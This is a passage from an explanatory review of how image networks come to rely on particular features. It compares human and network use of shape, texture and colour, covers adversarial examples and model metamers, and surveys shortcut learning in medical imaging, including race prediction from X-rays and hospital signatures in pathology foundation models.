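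Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly kept edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from written names instead of icons, with an extra button for "not clear".

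The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

| Viewer | Accuracy on intact images | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
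| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The claim about local shape depends on comparing the columns, which is risky because the treatments differ in strength. By their measures, the filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people and models within a column is safer. When texture was weakened, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. The network therefore depended on texture more than people did, which is part of what Geirhos and colleagues had claimed.

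The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and similar accuracy on intact images, yet one keeps 28% of its accuracy on finely shuffled images and the other keeps 62%. Some of this difference may come from familiarity, since modern training often blanks out parts of images, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles shuffling. Some newer designs, such as EfficientNet, do not help.

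A network can look strongly biased towards texture on one of these tests and independent of it on the other. Suppose that a network adds up evidence, with texture contributing 3 points towards an object and shape 2. It always answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin, so its shape bias is 0%. If a filter removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the 2 points from shape still put "cat" ahead of every other animal, so accuracy doesn't fall. Testing whether a network can manage without a cue therefore requires suppressing that cue, because a conflict between cues only shows which one has more influence. Both tests matter in practice, because some distribution shifts remove a cue and others make it misleading.

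Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on satellite, aerial and medical images. Weakening the texture reduced performance much more on five collections of satellite and aerial images than on everyday photographs. On most of five medical collections, removing the colour caused the most noticeable drop in performance. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns, and stained tissue differs in colour, so the same architecture learned to rely on the features that were useful in each dataset.

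### Visible features that people fail to learn

Everyday photographs cannot show whether people would switch to another cue if it worked better, because shape usually works well. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, therefore taught people and networks to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of small coloured patches arranged in five bars. The layout of the bars gave it an overall shape, which indicated the category, and so did a second feature:

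- the colour and position of one patch
- the colour of one bar
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

Each combination had its own group of 25 people, who practised on 300 figures and were told after each answer whether they were right. Some of the test figures had only the second feature, with the bars scattered at random. People who had trained with one of the first three features scored between 20% and 24% on these, where chance is 20%, so they had learned only the shape. A ResNet-50 learned both features but relied more on the second.

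In another version, shape was present in only 80% of the training figures, while the second feature was always there. Someone who used shape alone could get about 84% right, counting lucky guesses on the rest, while someone who used the second feature could get a perfect score. People still ignored the second feature and scored 18–24% when it was the only clue. The network relied on it almost entirely. Whole-figure colour was the exception for people: 13 of 25 relied on it when it was as predictive as shape, and 18 did when it was more predictive.

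People still failed to learn some features when shape could not compete with them. With no consistent shape in the training figures, they reached 98.7% using whole-figure colour and 52.4% using patch size, but stayed at chance with the colour of one bar (21.5%) or the single patch (17.5%), while the network learned all four features. In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which feature to look for, showed them examples, gave them three seconds per figure instead of one and raised the bonus for good performance. People still scored no better than chance on the bar and the patch.

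Poor eyesight doesn't explain why people could not learn which of several patches went with which category, either. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same position in a second figure. They typically missed by a quarter of a patch's width, so they could see the patch and remember where it was. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that working memory limits learning, since a learner has to hold several colours in mind and compare them from one figure to the next.

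These features are therefore visible and meaningful to people, who had not rejected them as irrelevant but failed to learn them in the time they had. The networks' task was easier in one respect, because they went through 2,000 training figures repeatedly until they stopped improving, whereas people saw a few hundred figures once. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn some of the features, such as patch size, with much more practice.

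The experiments also separate two reasons why a network might use a feature that people ignore. When shape and the second feature were equally predictive, using either met the training objective equally well, so the network's preference came from its inductive bias. When the second feature was more predictive, using it also met the objective better. Earlier training on the repainted ImageNet images made the network use shape more in the first case, but in the second it still relied on the other feature, even when Malhotra and colleagues froze 49 of its 50 layers.

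### Small changes that influence people

Adversarial examples distinguish people from networks sharply only if the changes that fool networks don't affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people with images designed to fool ten networks at once. They added a layer to the networks that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The changes, of up to 32 out of 256 brightness levels, were visible, but people with unlimited time would generally still name the object correctly.

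People saw each image for about 65 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the adversarial pattern upside down before adding it, so it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture. Each person did up to three tasks, and in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task, accuracy was lower with the adversarial pattern than with the inverted one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to analyse the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

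An adversarial pattern might cause errors just by covering up important parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also made people choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, when the picture belonged to neither. One such picture was an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the class that the pattern was designed for more often than chance.

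Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, for instance an omelette altered towards "cat" and one altered towards "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Averaged over the sizes of change, people's choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Because the answer changed with the question, people can't just have been choosing the clearer or more distorted picture.

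With the smallest change, people gave the answer the images were designed to produce on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the images. Assuming that a viewer either follows the change or guesses, people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. The effect on people is real but tiny, and it appeared in an unusual task in which the obvious content of the picture could not help. When people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few mistakes even with the largest changes.

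Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict how a network would label images made to fool it, including some that look like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) attribute much of this to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because its changes were slight and both pictures visibly showed the same thing.

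Some of the patterns that networks use therefore also slightly influence people's judgement. This fits the evidence from Springer and colleagues that some non-robust features are fragments of things people recognise. Networks give such patterns far more weight than people do, at least in the images tested.

### Metamers

Researchers can also search for images that look different to people but are the same to a network, the reverse of adversarial examples. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural image or sound does.

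Suppose a layer of a network outputs only the sum of two pixel values. Images with the values (3, 5) and (8, 0) both give 8, so they are metamers for that layer. Every later layer receives the same 8 and cannot distinguish the two images. If a network discards only information that people do not need for recognition, people should still recognise its metamers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran this test on networks for vision and hearing. They recorded the activity A of one layer for a natural image or sound, then started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to reduce

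‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the layer's activity for the artificial input. They kept the result only if the match was far better than for random pairs of natural inputs and the network gave both inputs the same label.

Feather and colleagues tested about 20 people in each experiment. In the image experiments, participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose among 16 categories. In the speech experiments, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, out of 793 possible words. Metamers made from early layers were usually easy to recognise, since those layers discard little. Recognition fell for metamers made from later layers, and for the last layers of ten standard image networks it was close to chance. Many of those images looked like noise, and the late-layer metamers of the two speech networks sounded like noise. The networks still classified nearly all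 of these late-layer metamers the same way as the originals.

Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did networks trained on the repainted ImageNet images. Reducing a network's reliance on texture was therefore not enough to make its metamers recognisable.

Other networks could not recognise most of these images either. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others, which generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Much of the information a network discards must therefore be specific to that network, even though all the networks do well on ordinary photographs. Across networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too.

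This is strong evidence of under-specification for inputs far from the training data, and Feather and colleagues explain the differences in much the same way. However, the networks differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chance as retraining with new seeds does. The images were also ones that no camera would produce, and networks that give different answers for noise may still give the same answer for a photograph from a new hospital.

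Adversarial examples often fool several networks, but metamers for one network are rarely metamers for another. This is possible because networks can share features they respond to and still differ in what they ignore. A training objective that doesn't constrain what networks ignore would leave such differences.

If the gaps are specific to each network, an image that has to match the original in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In the two-pixel example, a second network might output the first value minus the second, and only (3, 5) gives both a sum of 8 and a difference of −2. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusted each image for several networks in turn, switching every ten steps. The joint metamers for four convolutional networks stayed recognisable even when they matched layers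 80% of the way through each network, but those for four transformers did not.

Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so human participants have yet to confirm the result. The transformers' failure suggests that combining networks helps only if they do not share the same gaps. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) found signs of shared gaps in 80 networks from 15 architecture families, all fitted to predict brain activity (*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*). Images made jointly for one family preserved that family's predictions much better than those of other families, with an average error of 0.087 for that family and 0.413 for the others. An error of 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images. Part of this advantage is built in, because the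 networks used to make the images were also among those used to evaluate them.

In Feather and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training also made late-layer image metamers clearly more recognisable to people and to other networks, while training on random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised these metamers less well than natural images, and because they chose from 16 categories, they could have guessed correctly from a badly distorted picture. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more attack-resistant ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

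In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that keep a network's response to a category, such as "cup", nearly constant while changing an earlier stage of processing as much as possible. When they maximised the change in the pixels, 25 people recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 better than those from a standard one. This advantage shrank when they maximised the change in a deep layer instead. Adversarial training seems to make a network respond more like people do to changes in pixels, but not to changes in more abstract properties such as pose.

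Individual people might also fail to notice differences that others notice, which would make the networks less unusual. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because making a metamer requires access to a system's internal responses, and nobody can record a person's brain in enough detail. They argue that these failures are not inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. *MAME* (2026) describes a way to search for metamers using people's perceptual judgements as feedback, which may eventually let researchers compare people with one another in the same way.

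## Evidence from medical imaging

The experiments with people mostly used everyday objects and artificial figures. Doctors train for years to interpret medical scans, yet neural networks can extract information from them that experts generally cannot. It is harder to find out whether a diagnostic model uses that information.

### Predicting race from scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' race from their scans, a task that radiologists widely assume is almost impossible. They used patients' self-reported race and treat race as a social category rather than a biological one. Their data included three collections of more than 200,000 chest X-rays each, two of them public (MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert).

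The networks predicted race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even when the test images came from a different hospital system. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether known differences between the racial groups could explain these results, by predicting race from those differences alone.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
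|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

They also tested whether body-mass index, disease or bone density could explain how well the image networks predicted race. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes, and about 0.94 among patients with no disease label. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, so they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears. The AUC stayed at 0.96 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other, although some bone may have remained visible.

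These tests make each simple explanation unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a mixture of causes. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray also shows where the tissue is. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which suggests that disease might matter more than the labels indicate, although balancing the data may also have left too few images to learn from.

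Gichoya and colleagues next removed information from the images. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Performance fell sharply under the low-pass filter only when the images were badly degraded. Performance stayed high under the high-pass filter even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks did better than chance with images of only 4 × 4 pixels.

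The signal was also spread across the image. When the researchers divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one section made little difference, and a single section was usually almost as informative as the whole image. The area outside the lungs gave better predictions than the lungs, but neither did as well as the complete X-ray.

These experiments show that scans contain information about race that a diagnostic model could also use. They do not show under-specification or structural conflict, because the networks were trained to predict race and learned to do so.

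### The search for an explanation

A signal in nearly every part of an image could come from how the image was made, since exposure and processing affect the whole picture. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, therefore asked whether pixel brightness could reveal race without any anatomy. They counted the pixels at each brightness level, which discards all information about where the pixels are. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that these counts were enough to identify race.

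Gichoya and colleagues found that average brightness gave an AUC of only 0.5, but counts of the pixels at each brightness level contain more information than an average. An image with half its pixels at 0 and half at 200 has the same average as one with every pixel at 100.

The counts could still reflect patients' bodies, the imaging procedure or both. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by Lotter in *Nature Communications* for the finding that technical settings such as view position contribute substantially to race prediction. The X-ray beam can pass through the chest from back to front, usually while the patient stands, or from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. If hospitals use these views at different rates for different groups, the view gives some information about race. Lotter also found that reducing the influence of such factors reduced underdiagnosis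 bias.

This weakens Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment still predicted race well, but one hospital can use both views.

View position cannot explain the whole result unless the groups differ enormously. If a fraction p of one group and a smaller fraction q of another have the bedside view, a model that knows only the view has an AUC of

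1/2 + (p − q)/2

If an imaging setting were used for 60% of patients in one group and 40% in another, that setting alone would distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.95 would require a difference of 90 percentage points. Several settings together could distinguish the groups better than one, but these studies do not establish how much of the signal comes from imaging and how much from patients' bodies.

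The parts of an image that networks use to predict race may differ between types of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) examined moving MRI images of the heart from White and Black participants in the UK Biobank. Networks that predicted race relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced their accuracy almost to chance. In chest X-rays, by contrast, most small patches contained information about race.

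### Containing information and using it

Gichoya and colleagues write that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that affect patients' health. They base this on earlier reports of unequal performance, since their own experiments did not test for new disparities. A network's features can contain information about race even if its diagnoses do not depend on that information.

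Suppose a network reduces each scan to two numbers, a and b. It predicts disease from a + b, while race happens to correspond to a − b. Patients with the numbers (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4, but a − b is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. A new output trained on these features could predict race perfectly, even though race has no effect on the disease score.

Researchers often run this test on real networks by freezing a network trained for diagnosis and replacing only its last layer with one that predicts race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) show why a positive result proves little. They applied the test to CheXpert using four networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

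| Training of the frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnosis, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed a medical scan, yet its features predicted race about as well as those of the diagnostic network. The test therefore cannot show that training for diagnosis taught a network to recognise race. Retraining with new seeds doesn't help much. Sutariya and Petersen found an AUC of 0.639 for race across five copies of a diagnostic network, with a standard deviation of 0.003, but copies that contain the same information could still use it differently.

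Glocker and colleagues also compared error rates across racial groups. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient with a recorded abnormality whom the model labels as normal. With a single threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients, the rate in MIMIC-CXR was 25% for Black patients, 19% for White patients and 17% for Asian patients. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease, the false-positive rates became 21%, 20% and 19%, so most of the gap had come from differences in the makeup of the groups.

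Resampling did not remove every gap. The CheXpert model still detected 72% of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

To test more directly whether diagnostic models use race, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, this network might have diagnosed disease better than the network trained on disease alone, but their AUCs were nearly the same. Race and disease also varied mostly in different directions in the joint network's features. These results are evidence against a strong relationship between the tasks, in which race would improve the diagnosis. However, a diagnostic network that already used race would gain little from also being trained to predict it. They consider this explanation unlikely because the diagnostic network's features were much less informative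 about race than the joint network's, with an AUC about 0.17 lower. They found no strong evidence that the models use race, but some statistical tests linked race to the output for effusion.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) gives another reason not to infer that a model uses race from unequal error rates. It tested 299 models, one for each pairing of 13 findings with 23 encoders, the networks that turn X-rays into features. No model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups on data from either of two hospitals, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. But when all groups shared a threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. This could happen if scores were generally higher for one group, just as ink on skin photographs caused many false alarms but changed the AUC little.

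One of the encoders had random weights, and all 13 models built on it had a significant gap, with a median of 0.093. The median gap was 0.089 for encoders pretrained on the original mix of patients and 0.096 for those pretrained on racially balanced data. A gap can therefore appear without pretraining that teaches an encoder about race. The final layer could still be using race, since even random features contain some information about it.

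Other comparisons suggest that models use the demographic information they contain. In 2024, researchers found that the models best at predicting demographic attributes also had the largest fairness gaps, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a chest X-ray model contained far more information about race than radiologists could extract, and that it had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did. These findings are correlations, and models that contain more demographic information may also differ in other ways that affect their errors.

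Automated searches for shortcuts have the same limitation when they examine only a model's features. They can also give false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detection methods, and three of them always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, only three or four detected race in the features of networks applied to CheXpert.

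### Changing how much a model encodes

An experimenter can test whether a network uses an attribute by changing how strongly the network encodes it and checking whether the network's errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They gave a diagnostic network a second output that predicts an attribute such as age, and let the training signal from that output affect the layers both outputs share. Multiplying this signal by a positive number makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, while a negative number pushes them to remove information about age.

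Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each experiment, one for each combination of 25 multipliers and five random seeds. They measured how well a new output layer could predict the attribute from each network's features, and how much the network's error rates varied with the attribute. If the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, they take this as evidence of a shortcut. In the effusion experiments, they excluded networks with poor diagnostic accuracy, because removing too much information can make any network useless.

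In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding tended to have more unequal error rates. The age gap is the difference in average age between patients with and without the condition in the training data.

| Condition and attribute | Age gap in the data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion and age, deliberately biased data | 11 years | 0.67 |
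| Effusion and age, balanced data | close to zero | −0.12, not significant |
| Enlarged heart and race | n/a | 0.47 |
| Acne and age | 19 years | 0.18, not significant |

How well a network encoded age was a poor guide to its fairness. Some networks trained on balanced data and some trained on biased data predicted age about equally well, with an average error of about nine years. But error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the first group and 47% in the second.

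Brown and colleagues deliberately created a structural conflict in the biased effusion data. They removed some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. This made age more useful for the diagnosis, and the average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901. Reducing how strongly the model encoded age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly lowered accuracy.

The enlarged-heart result is closer to under-specification. Some networks were as accurate as the ordinary ones but fairer, so the objective did not require the less fair behaviour. An inductive bias could still make ordinary training favour the less fair networks.

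The acne result supports neither diagnosis. Age was strongly associated with acne, the networks encoded age, and their error rates differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Changing how the networks encoded age had no clear effect on those differences, but the correlation had a p-value of 0.07, so a weak shortcut remains possible. Acne might also look different in older patients, or the training data might contain too few of them.

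Shortcut testing is limited, particularly for race, because pushing a network to discard information about race also pushes it to discard anything that helps predict race, such as view position. If fairness improves, the removal of any of these features could be the cause. Brown and colleagues also note that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm it does.

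Even a perfect test of whether a model uses a feature could not establish whether that use is wrong. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' scans are labeled as showing effusion, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. If a model gives Black patients lower scores for effusion, the scores may reflect a real difference in how common the condition is, or the model may be repeating the mistakes of doctors who missed effusions in Black patients. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, so analyzing them cannot show which explanation is correct. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct wrong labels, and that experts would have to examine the scans again.

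### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Race could affect a scan through people's bodies or the care they receive. But in a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose labels with no plausible medical connection to the scan. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls it moderate for refried beans.

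Hill and colleagues attribute the results to confounders, which are differences between the patients or images that happen to correlate with the label. These included the X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic where the patient was examined. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

A network can predict whether people drink beer by recognising only the clinic that examined them. In an example with invented numbers, two clinics each examine 100 people, of whom 80 drink beer at the first and 40 at the second. If the network predicts that everyone at the first clinic drinks beer and no one at the second does, it is right for 80 + 60 of the 200 people, or 70%, with an AUC of about 0.71. It would do about as well on held-out patients from the same two clinics, but its rule would be useless at a third clinic.

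If the knee itself contains no information about beer, this is an extreme structural conflict, because a predictor can use only confounders. The choice of confounder, however, may be under-specified. When Hill and colleagues tried, with only limited success, to remove one source of information, the networks learned to use another that they had previously ignored. Several confounders evidently carried overlapping information about the label.

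The study does not rule out every indirect connection through the body. Diet could be associated with weight, for example, and weight might be visible in the soft tissue around a knee. If so, some real signal could remain after removing clinic and equipment effects, though the X-ray would still not be a sensible test for beer drinking.

Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, are little help for detecting shortcuts. In the refried-bean experiment, they highlighted parts of the knee even though nothing there was relevant to the prediction. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested networks by hiding different regions of the image. It found strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, accuracy showed no sign of a shortcut, but *Mask of Truth* warns that a model can rely on the correct region while using the wrong feature within it.

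### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue on slides. Pathology foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on images of these slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. A model turns each small tile of a slide image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers can train a simple classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled examples. Stains, scanners and laboratory procedures differ between hospitals, so the embeddings can also contain information that identifies the hospital.

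de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They defined a robustness index, summed over all tiles, as

neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

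An index above 1 means that tiles are more often close to tiles with the same cancer type than to tiles from the same centre. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and the lowest score was 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from each model's embeddings in 93–99% of cases, compared with 69–83% for the cancer type.

de Jong and colleagues also found evidence that this information affects diagnoses. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each tile the most common label among similar tiles. When it was wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, one in five would come from the tile's own centre. For the model Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre more than 95% of the time. Another type of classifier, which can give some parts of the embedding less weight, tended to make mistakes on the same tiles.

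Later work by Kömen and colleagues changed the index. A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre does not show which of the two made it similar, but the original formula counts it on both sides of the division. The newer index ignores such neighbours, along with those that share neither, and calculates

SO ÷ (SO + OS)

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS is the number with other biology from the same centre. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two kinds are equally common. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 25 share both properties, 5 share only the biology, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The original index is 30/40, or 0.75, while the newer one is 5/20, or 0.25. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable.

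*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that PathoROB, the benchmark for the newer index, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that Kömen and colleagues' scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust.

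In July 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens published *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, which identifies another problem with the index. It uses only tiles that have at least one SO or OS neighbour among their closest few. On tiles from the Camelyon cancer slides, labelled as tumour or normal, this left between 10% and 46% of the tiles, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from every tile until they find five neighbours of each kind. Let d(SO) and d(OS) be the average distances to those neighbours. The tile's margin is

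(d(OS) − d(SO)) ÷ (d(OS) + d(SO))

If the distances are 0.3 for OS and 0.2 for SO, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that tiles from the same centre with different biology are closer than tiles from other centres with the same biology.

On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, and the medians ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. A positive median can hide tiles for which the hospital signature dominates, because every model had some tiles with negative margins. The share of such tiles ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

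Margins describe embeddings, so Grisi and colleagues also tested whether margins predict the use of shortcuts. They trained simple classifiers on data in which the biological label and the medical centre were increasingly correlated. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks for test images from familiar centres. The correlations were weaker for images from new centres, at 0.64 to 0.85. The original type of index predicted the losses at familiar centres about as well, so the main advantage of margins is that they identify vulnerable tiles.

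This experiment can produce both structural conflict and under-specification. When tumour status and centre are partly correlated, the objective favours using both, which is structural conflict. When they are perfectly correlated, the task is under-specified because either one fits the training labels. The model's reliance on one or the other then depends on which is easier to extract from the embedding, as in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data.

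The pretrained models are evidence of under-specification. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier using either CONCH or Hibou-L distinguishes tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy, but the median margin is 0.20 for CONCH and −0.44 for Hibou-L. As with the retrained retinal models, accuracy does not reveal the difference. However, CONCH and Hibou-L also differ in architecture and training data.

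Pretraining without labels may also lead models to encode hospital signatures, because it rewards a model for capturing any pattern that recurs across images. But models can encode these signatures without pretraining on tissue. A control model trained on everyday photographs identified the centre with 91% accuracy, compared with 91% to almost 100% for the pathology models. The control also had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models.

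A model that strongly encodes which slide a tile came from can still do better than other models on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides, each from a different patient. HistoEncoder encoded the slide's identity most strongly and was also the most accurate on slides it had not been trained on, at 59.7%. All seven models were 20 to 27 percentage points more accurate when the training data included other tiles from the same slide. With so few slides, this comparison is only suggestive, and part of the 20-to-27-point gap could come from real biological differences between patients.

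The same ambiguity affects comparisons between hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their stains and scanners, so a feature that identifies the hospital may also carry information about disease. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove the hospital signature afterwards without also removing some of that information. Ordinary slides cannot separate the effects of patients and equipment, because each hospital uses its own equipment on its own patients' slides. Scanning the same slide on two machines would isolate the effect of the scanner, since the tissue and stain would stay the same.

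## Attempts to control which features a model uses

An attempt to stop models from using an unwanted feature also tests why they use it, because the result shows whether models can remain as accurate on ordinary data without it.

### Training models that have to differ

A new random seed often leads to a model that uses the same features as the old one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore trained several models side by side and penalised them for being alike. They compared the models' input gradients. An input gradient records how much a model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, so it shows which pixels the output depends on. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂ on the same image, the penalty is

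cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² ÷ (‖g₁‖² ‖g₂‖²)

It is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. At right angles, tiny random changes to the image affect the two outputs independently, so Teney and colleagues call this the independence constraint.

On its own, the constraint is too easy to satisfy. For example, if an image consists of three numbers (a, b, c), and c is 0 in every real image, one model could compute a + c and another a − c. Their gradients, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), are at right angles, yet both models output a for every real image. Photographs have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, so models' gradients can easily differ without changing their outputs on real images. Teney and colleagues therefore used unlabelled images to estimate the directions in which real images vary, and added a penalty on any part of a gradient that points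 away from those directions. In the example, this penalty stops the models from using c, so one of them has to use b.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training collages, each picture alone was enough to predict the label. Each test set kept one picture informative and randomised the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, where guessing gives 50%.

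| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Independence constraint, 8 models | 99.7% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Independence constraint, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both constraints, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both constraints, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
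| Training on data like the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

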